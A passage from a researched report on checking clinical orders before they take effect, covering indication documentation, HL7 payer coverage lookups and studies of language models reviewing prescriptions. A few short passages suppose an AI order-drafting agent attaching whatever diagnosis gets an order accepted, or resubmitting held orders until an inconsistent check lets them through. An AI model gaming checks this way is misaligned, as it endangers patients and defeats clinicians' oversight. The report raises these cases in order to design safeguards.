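Walton's lansoprazole alert shows how a false diagnosis can enter the record. Clinicians added a diagnosis to the problem list after 38% of these alerts, but an accurate one after only 9%, so roughly three in four of the added diagnoses were wrong. The first screen listed the approved indications, and picking one was the fastest way to continue. The clinicians' answers indicated less off-label use than the charts showed. Clinicians typed a reason instead in only ten cases, and nine of those reasons were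 accurate.

*Indication documentation and indication-based prescribing within electronic prescribing systems* (Feather, Appelbaum and colleagues, 2023), a review of 21 studies, found a similar pattern. It describes a study of antibiotic orders in which 94.5% of the indications prescribers chose from a list were appropriate for the drug, compared with 74.6% of those they typed. But the chosen indications were less likely to be true, so the list may have made prescribing look better than it was.

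In another study in the review, accuracy fell with each extra indication the software offered for a drug. Some prescribers in that study typed nonsense into the free-text box to get past an approval system, and junior doctors said their seniors could pressure them to use such workarounds. Two other studies, one of antibiotics and one of acid-reducing drugs, found fewer orders with inappropriate indications but no drop in overall use. Some prescribers may have learned to pick a more acceptable reason for the same order.

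The wording of a choice might also matter. Vanderbilt University Medical Center began requiring an indication for outpatient antibiotics in 2022, and its list labeled bronchitis as a condition for which antibiotics are "typically not indicated". Oertli, Staub and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of mandatory indications for outpatient antibiotic orders on accurate tracking*, found that the indication matched the doctor's note in 88.9% of bronchitis cases, while the billing code had matched in 92.3% the year before. They suspect the label caused the drop, since matches improved for almost every other condition, but it could easily be due to chance.

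An AI system that drafts orders could make this worse. If its developers reward it for getting orders through, it may learn to attach whichever diagnosis the table accepts.

### Whether every prescription should state its indication

Medication safety organizations have recommended putting the indication on prescriptions for nearly four decades, according to *Comparison of a Prototype for Indications-Based Prescribing With 2 Commercial Prescribing Systems*. Walton and colleagues note that the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, has required them since 2009 to compare inpatient drug orders with approved indications. Stating the indication helps pharmacists spot a wrong drug, patients understand what a medicine is for, and later doctors decide whether to stop it.

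The evidence on prescribing is mostly favorable. In the review by Feather and colleagues, six of eight studies found that more orders were appropriate after hospitals or clinics introduced some way of recording indications. One was a randomized trial on antibiotics that tested several methods, including asking prescribers to justify the order. Inappropriate prescribing fell by 16 to 18 percentage points in the intervention groups, but it also fell by 11 points in the control group. Only five of the review's 21 studies used a randomized or similarly strong design.

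At Vanderbilt's walk-in clinics, the required indication matched the doctor's note in 95.2% of the 644 visits that Oertli and colleagues reviewed. The share of antibiotics that neither local nor national guidelines supported fell from 20.8% to 15%. However, the reviewers knew which period each prescription came from, and a doctor who wanted to justify an antibiotic could have put the same wrong diagnosis in both the note and the order. Four prescriptions had no indication because clinicians had used favorite orders that were saved before the change and skipped the new field, though a check at the commit would have caught them.

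An electronic prescribing system in Quebec has collected some of the most accurate indications. It requires family doctors to enter at least one indication for every prescription, either typed or chosen from a menu that mixes approved and off-label uses without marking which is which. According to *Assessing the accuracy of using diagnostic codes from administrative data*, 97.0% of the recorded indications were correct when checked against a chart review. Mixing the two kinds of use removes one temptation that Walton's alert created. But the Quebec doctors had volunteered, were younger than average and treated their own patients, while trainees wrote most of the orders in Walton's study.

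Prescribers object that they don't always know the indication. *What do Australian consumers, pharmacists and prescribers think about documenting indications* points out that doctors often start treatment before they have a firm diagnosis. Junior hospital doctors also write orders that someone else decided on. A required indication field should therefore accept a symptom or a suspected condition, or it will push prescribers to record a diagnosis they don't yet have.

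Prescribers also worry about time and about printing private conditions on medicine labels, although the patients interviewed mostly welcomed the information. In one antibiotic study in Feather's review, prescribers estimated that a three-step form added up to 20 seconds, and 21 of 60 complained about the time or saw little benefit. Walton and colleagues conclude that their results should raise concerns about requiring indications, at least without much better software.

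In another approach, the prescriber first enters the condition being treated and the software suggests suitable drugs or doses, so giving the reason for an order saves work. Feather and colleagues report that in a randomized test of one US prototype, prescribers made errors in 5.5% of orders, compared with an average of 29.7% on two commercial systems.

A London test of a related tool, which takes the drug and the indication and calculates the dose, had similar results. Feather, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing safety, performance and user perceptions of a patient-specific indication-based prescribing tool*, had 24 clinicians write 240 simulated orders. With the tool, 6.6% contained an error, against 28.3% without it, and the median time per order fell from 198 to 164 seconds. Some of the researchers work for the company that makes the tool. Most of the errors it prevented were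 wrong doses. Each scenario stated the indication on paper, so the test doesn't show whether busy clinicians would enter the true indication.

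## Coverage rules checked when an order is signed

A patient's insurer may also want to know why a doctor ordered a service, because it pays for some services only under certain conditions. A health plan may exclude a service or require prior authorization, meaning the payer (the insurer or public program paying for the care) must approve it in advance. Clinics can look up these rules on the payer's website or by phone. Clinics that don't check may learn of a rule weeks later, when the payer denies the claim. Record software can now look up the rules while the order is still a draft.

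### From the ordering screen to the payer

The lookup relies on CDS Hooks, a standard for connecting health records to outside decision support. It is maintained by HL7, an organization that publishes standards for exchanging health data. A hook is a moment in a clinician's work, such as opening a chart or signing an order, when the record software sends a message to an outside service and receives advice. The reply can take two forms. A card is a short message for the clinician, marked as information, a warning or critical, and it may include a button that changes the order. A system action is a change that the record software can apply without showing a card.

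According to HL7's *Order Sign*, the order-sign hook fires when a clinician is ready to sign, and is among the last events before an order leaves draft status. Its message identifies the user and the patient, and contains every unsigned order from the session in full detail. HL7 expects the user to be a practitioner, so a hospital that lets an AI agent write orders would have to decide whom to identify as the user.

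HL7's *Coverage Requirements Discovery* (2026), a separate guide, covers how payers use these hooks. Version 2.2.1, dated March 27, 2026, is a standard for trial use, which HL7 expects to revise as early adopters report problems.

Under the guide, the record software can also send the patient's details and insurance, along with the people, places, drugs and devices involved in the order. This standard set doesn't include notes, test results or the problem list. A payer that needs them can query the record with a temporary key, which should expire within 30 seconds. HL7's *Foundational Requirements* tells payers to look up whatever they can this way before asking a clinician to fill in a form.

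### A head scan for a new headache

HL7's *Use Cases* includes an imaging order for Mrs. Jones, who is 35 and has had increasingly frequent headaches for two weeks. Her examination is normal, but Dr. Good wants a CT scan of her head to check for a mass.

As Dr. Good fills in the order, the record software contacts the payer's server in the background so that the server has time to look up Mrs. Jones's plan and its rules on head scans. When Dr. Good is ready to sign, the software sends the finished order. A few seconds later, the server replies that the plan requires prior authorization, along with clinical documents such as the progress note or earlier scans.

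The software stores the reply as an annotation on the order. The annotation's main parts, in the codes that HL7 (2026) defines, would be as follows.

| Part of the annotation | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| covered | covered | The plan pays for this kind of scan |
| pa-needed | auth-needed | The payer must approve it first |
| doc-needed | clinical | A clinician has to supply details |
| doc-purpose | withpa | The details go in with the authorization request |
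| questionnaire | a link | The form to complete |
| coverage-assertion-id | a reference number | The clinic quotes it on the claim |

Dr. Good opens an app to complete the paperwork and sends the supporting information to the imaging center with the referral. Sometimes no paperwork is needed because the server already has enough information to establish that the patient meets the payer's conditions. It can then return "satisfied" with an authorization number.

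An order doesn't show exactly how the imaging center will bill for the scan, so the payer has to infer the billing code, and its answer about coverage may apply only to certain codes, dates or locations. Both sides must keep logs in case the payer reports no requirements and later denies the claim. Payers must take their earlier answers into account when they process claims, and HL7's *Operational Considerations* suggests that contracts should hold them to any answer that hasn't expired.

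### Late answers and failed lookups

A payer's server normally has five seconds to reply. It has ten seconds for a booking, or for a signature if the software has sent nothing about that patient in the previous 24 hours. Payers must meet these limits 90% of the time. If a clinic signs 200 orders a day that need a reply, up to 20 replies could be late each day without any payer breaking the rule.

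When a reply is late, the record software may abandon the request or keep waiting in the background. Either way, it must let the clinician go ahead, so an unanswered lookup doesn't stop the order, just as an unanswered phone call didn't stop a *C. difficile* test in Pittsburgh. If an answer arrives after the clinician has moved on, the software should make it available, but HL7 also allows the software to ignore it.

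HL7 wrote these limits to protect clinicians' time. An agent loses nothing by waiting a minute, so a hospital could make agents wait for late replies on routine orders while letting clinicians continue without them.

If the server is running but can't work out the answer for technical reasons, it must reply "indeterminate" and explain why. If the server is down, the software gets an error or no reply, and HL7's *Supported Hooks* lets the software tell the clinician that the service is unavailable. HL7 asks payers to aim for 99.9% availability, which allows almost nine hours of downtime a year.

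An outage is easy to miss if a clinic has set its software to display only problems, because a blank screen might mean either that the plan covers the scan or that the connection has failed. HL7's *Narrative Conformance Statements* (2026) requires these clinics' systems to guard against this misreading.

The server must also return the code "not covered" when it can't find the patient among the plan's members, and give that as the reason. A mistyped membership number could therefore produce the same main code as a service the plan excludes. Software that acted on the main code alone would treat the typing error as a refusal to pay.

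### Who can stop the signature

The payer can't block an order through this exchange. Its annotation may add or change coverage information but must not alter anything else in the order. HL7 also forbids payers from putting this information on a card. The record software has to let the clinician see the coverage information, but an icon beside the order is enough. An icon is milder than a soft stop because the clinician can sign without dismissing anything.

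Payers can use cards for other advice, such as a cheaper drug or a treatment that the plan wants the patient to try first. A card may include an option to delete the draft order and create another, but the user has to accept the change. A hospital should be wary of letting an agent accept these changes by itself, because the payer could then change a patient's treatment without involving a clinician.

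Record software may hold up the signature while it waits for replies and until the clinician has had a chance to deal with any cards. Beyond that, the hospital and its software vendor decide what effect a reply has. HL7's bypass rule concerns slow replies, so a hospital could still turn a quick "not covered" reply into a hard stop. That stop would be the hospital's policy, and the hospital would be responsible for any harm from the delay.

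HL7's *CDS Hook Response Profiles*, part of the previous version of the guide, recommends that payers mark most coverage requirements as information. A missing authorization may be critical for payment, but it is "at best" a warning for clinical care. The document reserves the critical label for matters of life and death or other serious clinical outcomes. It warns that if payers' alerts aren't useful, busy users will quickly learn to ignore them or ask someone to switch them off.

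### What federal rules require

The main federal requirements come from a rule that the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, released in January 2024. Gaynor and Ramsey, in *CMS Releases Interoperability and Prior Authorization Final Rule*, list the payers it applies to:

- Medicare Advantage plans, which are private alternatives to traditional Medicare
- state Medicaid programs and the Children's Health Insurance Program (CHIP)
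- managed care plans that serve Medicaid and CHIP patients
- insurers that sell plans on the federally run marketplaces

Traditional Medicare and employers' health plans are not on the list.

The rule's operational requirements generally took effect on January 1, 2026 (CMS, 2024). Since then, most payers have had 72 hours to decide an urgent request and seven calendar days to decide a standard one. According to CMS's *Prior Authorization* page, they generally have until January 1, 2027, to build the required electronic connections, including one that lets a clinic's software check whether a service needs authorization and submit the request. As of early December 2026, that deadline is less than a month away. Exact dates vary by type of payer.

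The 2024 rule recommends HL7's coverage guide but does not require it, so the guide's five-second limit is voluntary. The rule also leaves out drugs. For example, CMS excludes drug authorizations from the information that payers must make available to patients. The new requirements therefore affect an AI-proposed head scan but not an AI-proposed prescription. They apply to payers, and do not require hospitals to hold an order until a payer approves it.

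Medicare once planned a clinical check on imaging orders. A 2014 law required doctors to consult appropriateness criteria, through approved software, before ordering a CT, MRI or nuclear medicine scan for a Medicare outpatient. The criteria, written by clinician-led groups such as the American College of Radiology, rate how well a type of scan suits a patient's condition. A doctor could still order a scan with a poor rating, but Medicare would pay for it only if the claim showed that the doctor had consulted the criteria.

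CMS began a test period in 2020 without withholding any payments. It never found a workable way to verify the consultations on claims, and feared that it would wrongly deny some claims. It paused the program and withdrew the regulations, effective January 1, 2024.

### Coverage problems and clinical problems

A coverage check can reveal several problems that call for different responses, and all of them differ from a missing indication. The first three examples in the table come from HL7's use cases.

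| Problem | Example | Who can resolve it |
|---|---|---|
| Not covered | A patient who is struggling with her weight would benefit from a dietitian, but her plan doesn't pay for nutrition counseling | The clinician and the patient, by choosing something else or paying |
| Needs authorization | Mrs. Jones's head scan | The payer, once the clinic or the imaging center asks |
| Needs documentation | A patient with lung disease needs oxygen at home, and the payer wants specific tests on file | The clinician or office staff, depending on what is missing |
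| Not medically indicated | An AI drafts a head scan after a patient mentions her sister's headaches | A clinician who knows the patient |

If the plan covers head scans without authorization, the payer will reply "covered" and "no-auth" to the last order, even though the headaches are another patient's. Mrs. Jones's scan has a documented reason but triggers a demand for paperwork. A hospital that used the coverage check as its safety check would pass the mistaken scan and hold hers. It needs a separate check for the indication, like the one in New York and Chicago.

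Coverage problems and clinical problems overlap. Payers have their own processes for deciding whether a service is necessary and appropriate, and HL7 lists whether the indication is appropriate among the things a payer might comment on. A payer that asks for test results before it pays for home oxygen is asking for evidence that a careful doctor would also want. If the results are missing because nobody did the test, the coverage check has found a clinical problem.

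HL7's *CRD Coverage Assertion Reasons Value Set* (2026) contains six standard reasons for a payer's answer, including inactive coverage, a member the payer can't find, and technical problems. None means that the patient doesn't need the service. Payers can add their own reasons, but software can't count on every payer to distinguish clinical objections from administrative ones.

Another of the six reasons is that the doctor has "gold card" status, which lets the payer waive its usual review. Payers typically give this status to clinicians whose past requests they have nearly always approved. But the doctor may have earned it by choosing orders personally, and an AI may have drafted the new order. If doctors approve AI drafts less carefully than they compose their own orders, the payer would be waiving review of orders that are less reliable than the ones that earned the status.

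### Whether to hold the order

The case for holding an order is mainly financial. HL7 warns that payers typically deny claims that don't meet their requirements, which can lead to delays, resubmissions and appeals, and may harm patients' health or cost them money. It gives no figures for these harms. If a patient has a scan without authorization, for example, the payer may refuse the claim, and the patient or the clinic may have to pay a bill that a short hold before the scan could have avoided.

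AI could make these mistakes more common. A clinician who approves several drafts at once may not check what each will cost the patient, and software can produce orders faster than office staff can obtain authorizations.

The case against holding is stronger, at least for orders that a clinician has reviewed. A payer's rule governs who pays, and a patient may need a scan urgently whether or not the paperwork is complete. The payer may take a week to answer a standard request, and if Mrs. Jones does have a tumor, leaving her order in draft that long could matter. A busy clinician might also forget a held order, as probably happened in Philadelphia.

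Holding an order at signing can also make a coverage requirement impossible to meet. HL7's *Coverage Information Codes* include a code for cases where the provider performing the service, such as an imaging center, must request the authorization. If the software keeps the order in draft until the authorization arrives, the imaging center never receives the order and can't request the authorization. Other coverage answers depend on where or when the patient will have the scan, which staff often decide after the doctor signs. The payer may also want certain documents only with the claim, after the scan.

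Even a clear "not covered" may not settle who will pay. When a patient has several insurers, the software asks only the one most likely to be primary, so another might still contribute. The patient may also choose to pay. In HL7's dietitian example, the doctor checks coverage before writing the referral, so the doctor and patient can discuss the cost, and they choose online videos and library books instead.

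An AI that drafts orders during the visit could make such conversations easier by triggering the coverage lookup while the patient is still in the room. However, the software would also send payers information about drafts that the clinician later rejects. HL7 bars payers from keeping the data except for audits or to help complete forms, but the lookups could still produce coverage messages about unwanted orders.

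For a routine scan, it makes more sense to let the order take effect and delay the booking. The clinician signs, the authorization request goes out, and the scheduler waits for the payer's answer unless the patient agrees to go ahead without it. HL7's guide supports this because payers must also return coverage information when staff book an appointment or choose who will perform the service. The patient may still wait, but the people who can act on the order can see it. Urgent orders should go ahead without waiting for the payer's answer.

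An agent that commits orders by itself needs a stricter rule, because no clinician is there to notice an icon or discuss the cost. If the payer replies that it doesn't cover a routine service, the agent should leave the order in draft and send it to a named staff member with the payer's reason. That person can correct a wrong membership number, look for other insurance or call the patient. If the plan covers the service but requires authorization, the agent can commit the order and start the request, provided the order has passed a separate check for its indication.

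## Language models checking real prescriptions and treatment plans

The reason for an order is often in the free-text notes, which a language model can read but which a payer's coverage check and a search of the problem list don't include. Researchers have tested several models on real patients' records and compared the results with pharmacists' or doctors' judgments. Clinicians wrote the orders in all of these studies, unlike in the tests where a model checks an AI agent's actions.

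### What fixed rules achieve

In April 2022, Mayo Clinic ran a rule-based check silently alongside its pharmacists, who review nearly every hospital drug order before dispensing. *Design and evaluation of an electronic prospective medication order review system*, by Ojha, Anderson and colleagues, compares the check with the pharmacists on 13,404 orders for ten common drugs, such as acetaminophen and potassium chloride. The rules covered the dose, route, frequency, allergies, laboratory values, duplicates and interactions. The published list of criteria does not include the indication.

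| | Passed the rules | Failed the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist approved the order | 7,388 | 5,745 |
| Pharmacist rejected or changed it, or someone canceled it first | 105 | 166 |

Pharmacists had not approved 166 (2.8%) of the 5,911 orders that failed the rules, compared with 2.0% of all orders, so failing the rules was only a weak sign that pharmacists would not approve an order. If Mayo had used the rules as a hard stop, about 97 of every 100 halts would have blocked an order that pharmacists had approved.

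The designers intended a different use, in which orders that passed would skip the pharmacist and orders that failed would go to one as before. The rules did better at this, since pharmacists had approved 98.6% of the orders that passed. Most of the 105 exceptions involved either a change of schedule or a pair of duplicate orders in which the rules passed one copy and the pharmacist approved the other.

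The pharmacists' approval is also an imperfect standard. They spent a median of ten seconds per order and approved a quarter of the orders in four seconds or less, so some of the 5,745 orders may have deserved a closer look. Becker's Hospital Review's *A ‘catch-22’ in hospital drug autoverification* reports that 73.4% of US hospitals used software that can approve orders on its own in 2023, up from 51.6% in 2016.

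A Shanghai hospital for eye, ear, nose and throat disorders checks prescriptions with software whose rules cover indications. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analyzed about 2.56 million prescriptions from 2024, of which the software flagged 123,914. The software has three levels of alert. A reminder needs no response, a warning requires the doctor to revise the prescription or enter a reason, and a mandatory alert requires a revision. The share of flagged prescriptions that did not go out was 0.99% after a reminder, 54.2% after a warning and 96.9% after a mandatory alert.

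An inappropriate indication was the most common reason for a flag, with 40,674 cases. Only 1.7% of those prescriptions were stopped, compared with 67.8% of those flagged for a questionable dose or frequency. Doctors may have trusted their own knowledge of why they had prescribed the drug, or the software may seldom have required a response. The totals imply that at least a fifth of the indication flags were only reminders, and the true share may be much higher.

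### A language model with a drug database

Language models sometimes invent facts about drugs. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Hybrid Knowledge-Grounded Framework for Safety and Traceability in Prescription Verification*, try to prevent this by making the model look the facts up. Their system, PharmGraph-Auditor, has a database drawn from drug documents, with the source text stored beside each fact. Tables hold numerical limits such as doses, and a network of links records which drugs interact and which ingredients they share. The system checks a prescription in four steps:

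1. A language model lists the checks that this patient and these drugs need.
2. A fixed program turns each check into a database query.
3. For dose limits and similar rules, the system picks the one that fits the patient most closely, such as a dose for a 65-year-old with poor kidney function. If there is no close match, it falls back on a more general rule.
4. A language model compares the prescription with the retrieved facts and writes a report that cites the source of each finding.

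If the database lists a lower dose for kidney disease but the record contains no kidney test, the system reports an "information gap" instead of guessing. A hospital could use this to distinguish orders that conflict with the record from orders that can't be checked because the record lacks the necessary information.

Zhu and colleagues report a precision of 0.79 and a recall of 0.95, but these figures come from made-up prescriptions. Precision is the share of flags that are right, and recall is the share of real problems that the system finds. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote more than 1,000 prescriptions that each broke a rule in the drug's package insert. Such errors suit a system whose database comes from the same kind of document. The test is more useful for comparing versions of the system:

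| Version | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Language model given the whole package insert | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| Full system | 0.79 | 0.95 |

The researchers also tested the system on the records of 100 real hospital patients. They checked each patient's prescriptions for five kinds of problem: indication, dose, contraindications, interactions, and special populations such as elderly patients or those with kidney disease. Of the 500 checks, 37 found a real problem. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

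| Reviewer | Problems found, of 37 | False alarms | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior pharmacist working from memory | 17 | 0 | 100% | 45.9% |
| Hospital's existing rules | 25 | 23 | 52.1% | 67.6% |
| PharmGraph-Auditor | 26 | 9 | 74.3% | 70.3% |

PharmGraph-Auditor found only one more problem than the rules the hospital had maintained for over 20 years, but it raised far fewer false alarms.

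The comparison may also favor the new system, because the same pharmacist decided which problems were real by reviewing the records again with help from PharmGraph-Auditor's own database. A problem that the pharmacist didn't recognize and the database didn't cover would not have counted as real. The pharmacist's perfect precision also means little, because it shows only that the second review upheld everything the first had flagged.

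### Why indications were the weak point

On the real records, PharmGraph-Auditor's precision was perfect or nearly perfect for doses, interactions and special populations, but only 0.46 for indications. The published percentages are consistent with about 13 indication flags, six of them correct, which would mean that indications accounted for about seven of the nine false alarms. The existing rules did even worse on indications.

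Zhu and colleagues give the example of 0.9% saline, which hospital staff use to dissolve other drugs and flush intravenous lines. The package insert doesn't list these uses as indications, so the system found no indication and flagged the order. Doctors wouldn't write a note to explain the saline, because everyone on the ward knows what it is for.

A hospital could add an exception for saline in minutes, but it would need another for every other routine use missing from drug labels. MedGuard had a similar problem with omeprazole for patients on steroids. Zhu and colleagues want to add common hospital practice to their database, which should reduce false alarms but could also let bad habits go unflagged.

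Reading the notes helped PharmGraph-Auditor find most of the problems involving special populations, such as patients with frailty or kidney impairment. The hospital's rules missed all of them because these facts were often in notes and laboratory reports that the rules couldn't use. Doctors tend to record reasons against an order, but they may not record the reason for a routine one, in which case a system that reads the notes better still won't find it.

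If the hospital had halted orders on the indication flags, more than half of the halts would have been false. Thirteen flags are too few for a reliable estimate, but nothing in this test supports halting orders based only on a model's judgment of the indication.

### Guidelines that did not fit the patient

*A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (Normand, Borsi and colleagues, 2025) tested gpt-oss-120b, a language model OpenAI released in August 2025, on a broader task. The model reviewed the records of patients in northwest England to find problems with their medication and propose what to do. It had no drug reference to consult, and it saw only coded data, such as diagnoses, test results and prescriptions, not the doctors' notes.

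The researchers chose 300 patients from a pool of 200,000 and excluded 23, mostly for poor data. They deliberately included many patients with known safety risks, so problems were much more common than in an ordinary practice. An experienced clinician then judged the model's answers for the remaining 277 patients.

The model had flagged all 206 patients in whom the clinician found a problem, a sensitivity of 100%, and had not flagged 59 of the 71 patients without one (83.1%). But it correctly identified every problem in only 121 of the 206, and proposed a fully appropriate response for 71 of those 121. The model was therefore completely right for 130 of the 277 patients (46.9%), including the 59 without a problem that it did not flag.

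The perfect sensitivity is probably overstated, because the clinician saw the model's answers while judging each case and would have more easily overlooked a problem the model had missed. Over ten runs on each patient, the model repeated an initial flag 96.4% of the time but an initial all-clear only 62.9% of the time. At those rates, a repeat run would agree with the first about 88% of the time. The clinician agreed with the first run more often, 95.7% of the time, which suggests that the model's answers influenced the clinician.

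This inconsistency would also be a problem for a pre-commit check. The same order, with the same record, might go through in the morning and be held in the afternoon. An agent that could keep resubmitting held orders would eventually get some of them through. A hospital could prevent this by keeping the first verdict until the order or the record changes.

Normand and colleagues counted 178 failures. Only 25 (14%) were factual, such as claiming that a brand of heart drug contained an opioid. The other 153 came from misjudging the situation:

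| Kind of failure | Cases |
|---|---|
| Acting with too much confidence on incomplete information | 51 |
| Applying a guideline without fitting it to the patient | 49 |
| Misunderstanding how British health care works | 30 |
| Choosing a sensible goal but an unsafe way to reach it | 23 |

In one case, an 80-year-old woman with heart disease, heart failure, kidney disease and frailty had stopped taking aspirin, a statin and two other heart drugs nine months earlier. The model recommended restarting all four. The clinician considered this inappropriate for someone so frail, for whom comfort may matter more than prevention.

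As with the sepsis patient whose problem list included hypertension, matching drugs to diagnoses would not have caught the problem. The software would have needed the reason someone had stopped all four drugs, and that reason might well have been in the notes the model didn't have.

The model also made the opposite mistake, overlooking a good reason for a drug. It recommended that one patient stop verapamil immediately, without recognizing that the drug was controlling the patient's heart rate. This was the only failure the clinician rated as potentially severe. In another case, the model treated two strengths of the blood pressure drug ramipril as a duplicate, although the patient needed both tablets to make up the intended dose.

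The clinician judged that about 92% of the failures would have caused no harm or mild harm if someone had followed the advice. That is somewhat reassuring for a routine review of long-term medicines, but the figure might be worse for urgent hospital orders.

### Green, yellow and red in Nairobi

Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya, has put a language model into everyday visits. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to review what the clinician has entered. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works.

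The software runs whenever a clinician finishes typing in a main field, such as notes, diagnosis or medications. GPT-4o then returns a color, a reason for it and a suggested action.

| Color | Meaning | What appears | What the clinician must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | No concern | A check mark | Nothing |
| Yellow | Moderate concern | A ringing bell | Nothing, though clicking it shows the advice |
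| Red | Safety-critical problem | A pop-up | View and acknowledge it before continuing |

After acknowledging a red warning, the clinician can leave the plan unchanged. The warning is therefore a soft stop, even though nobody can miss the pop-up when it works properly.

Penda's staff first considered running the model only when the clinician sent the patient to the pharmacy or laboratory. This is close to when orders take effect, but testing showed that it was too late, because the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient by then and was uncomfortable taking it back. A check at signing could cause the same awkwardness in any office visit, so an earlier warning may be useful even where a final check also runs.

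The staff also had to adjust what counted as red. Early versions gave too many red warnings about gaps in the patient's history. The gaps were real, but staff would have had to work very differently to fill them all, so Penda relaxed the standard. It still gave red warnings for missing vital signs, such as temperature and pulse. In another early version, acknowledging one red warning made the model review a half-written section and produce another red warning.

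Some false alarms persisted. One clinician complained of getting a red warning for prescribing injections "even after documenting that my patient vomits everything". The model apparently either missed this reason in the note or didn't treat it as valid.

### The first study and the red warnings left standing

From January to April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. The study covered 39,849 visits. Independent physicians rated the records from a random sample of visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. In the main period, from March, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. That is about one diagnostic error avoided for every 18 visits and one treatment error for every 14.

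Korom and colleagues also tracked the share of visits that ended with at least one warning still red. For clinicians without the tool, the software ran silently and recorded the color they would have seen. At first the share was 35–40% in both groups, so clinicians with the tool were doing little about its most serious warnings. By the end, the share had fallen to 20% with AI Consult and remained at 40% without it.

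Penda had reviewed the ignored warnings, found most of them sound, and tried to change how clinicians responded. Colleagues who used the tool well coached the others, and managers showed each clinician how their rate compared with everyone else's. Engineers had also cut the average response time to under three seconds. The study can't separate the effects of these changes, but the tool alone achieved little. In the first month, treatment errors were only 4.3% lower with AI Consult, a difference that could be due to chance.

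The share of visits where the first verdict in at least one category was a red warning also fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the tool, while it stayed at 45–50% in the other group. Clinicians with the tool may have learned to avoid common mistakes, or they may have learned what to write to avoid a red warning. Their notes grew longer over the study, but so did the other group's. The blinded physicians found fewer errors by clinicians with the tool, but they too judged only what the clinicians had written down.

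The colors matched the physicians' opinions fairly well. The table shows how often the physicians found an error in a part of the visit, by that part's final color.

| Final color | Diagnosis had an error | Treatment had an error |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 46.2% | 68.1% |
| Yellow | 35.3% | 54.0% |
| Green | 20.5% | 33.6% |

If Penda had blocked every treatment plan that stayed red, about a third of the blocked plans would have been ones in which physicians found no serious error. Physicians did find a serious error in a third of the green plans. Some of these errors, such as poor follow-up instructions, are omissions that would not justify a block. The physicians also often disagreed about what was an error, so it is not always clear whether a block would have been correct.

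A block also can't supply care that nobody has ordered. Early in the rollout, the model produced several red warnings recommending oxygen and another breathing assessment for an infant, who later died. Red warnings were not reliably visible at that stage, and nobody knows whether the clinician saw these.

OpenAI funded the study, and its staff helped analyze it and write it up. The improvement came with longer visits, a median of 16.4 minutes for clinicians with the tool compared with 13.0 minutes for the others.

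### The randomized trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) reports a later randomized trial that tested whether patients do better when clinicians have AI Consult. The trial ran at 16 Penda clinics from April to July 2025 and enrolled 9,691 patients and 103 clinical officers, 52 of whom had the tool. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, or suffering harm such as a missed diagnosis.

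Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinician had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinician did not. Some clinics contributed far more patients to one group than to the other. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* calls this a 23% decrease in treatment failures, which is misleading because the unadjusted rate was slightly higher with the tool.

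The trial could have detected a halving of the failure rate, but not a modest improvement. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told the broadcaster that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. His colleague Alastair Denniston points out in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many patients in primary care also recover with little treatment.

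Six Kenyan family physicians reviewed 2,000 visits. Compared with clinicians without the tool, those with it had about 70% higher odds of a better rating for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes. The trial found no clear difference in whether clinicians used antibiotics correctly. Median visit length was 11 minutes in both groups.

Clinicians could copy the software's suggestions into the record, which may explain some of the improvement in the notes. A hospital should mark copied suggestions so that a later check doesn't count them as independent evidence.

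The physicians also reviewed 1,000 red warnings. They rated the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 91.8% of cases, and as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4.2%. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered the clinicians' decisions about it unjustified in 71.6% of cases.

These figures suggest that a firmer response to red warnings could prevent some mistakes, but they don't show that 91.8% of halts would have been right. Advice to examine a patient again or complete the notes can be appropriate even when the prescription is sound and should be issued immediately. Before using red warnings to halt orders, Penda would need to ask the panel whether each order should have waited.

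Yellow warnings sometimes mattered too. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, was treating a baby for what looked like a cold when a yellow warning flagged the baby's fast heart rate. She listened to the heart, heard an abnormal sound and referred the baby to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. Njeri told Michigan Public that she finds the advice helpful about half the time and seldom wrong. Such advice is welcome as a suggestion but would be exhausting if every message held up an order.

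### How old the models are

The models in these studies are well behind those available in December 2026. The trial used a May 2025 version of GPT-4o, which first appeared in May 2024. Penda preferred it to slower reasoning models because late advice would be useless to a clinician with a patient in the room. Zhu and colleagues tested the construction of their database with GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-32B, which are also from 2024 and early 2025. The British study's gpt-oss-120b is 16 months old.

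Agweyu and colleagues say their results describe one moment in a fast-moving field and that newer models will probably reason better. In the British study, gpt-oss-120b scored 0.459 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.334 for a smaller version of the same model. Giving the larger model more time to reason didn't help, because the model then raised more false concerns. A version of Google's Gemma model trained on medical text scored 0.239.

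A newer model should correctly identify a heart drug as containing no opioid, and may be better at recognizing when a frail patient needs less treatment. It would still need access to the notes, and the notes would have to contain the reason. Normand and colleagues suggest letting the model request more information instead of requiring a verdict.

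## Agents that write orders in a simulated health record

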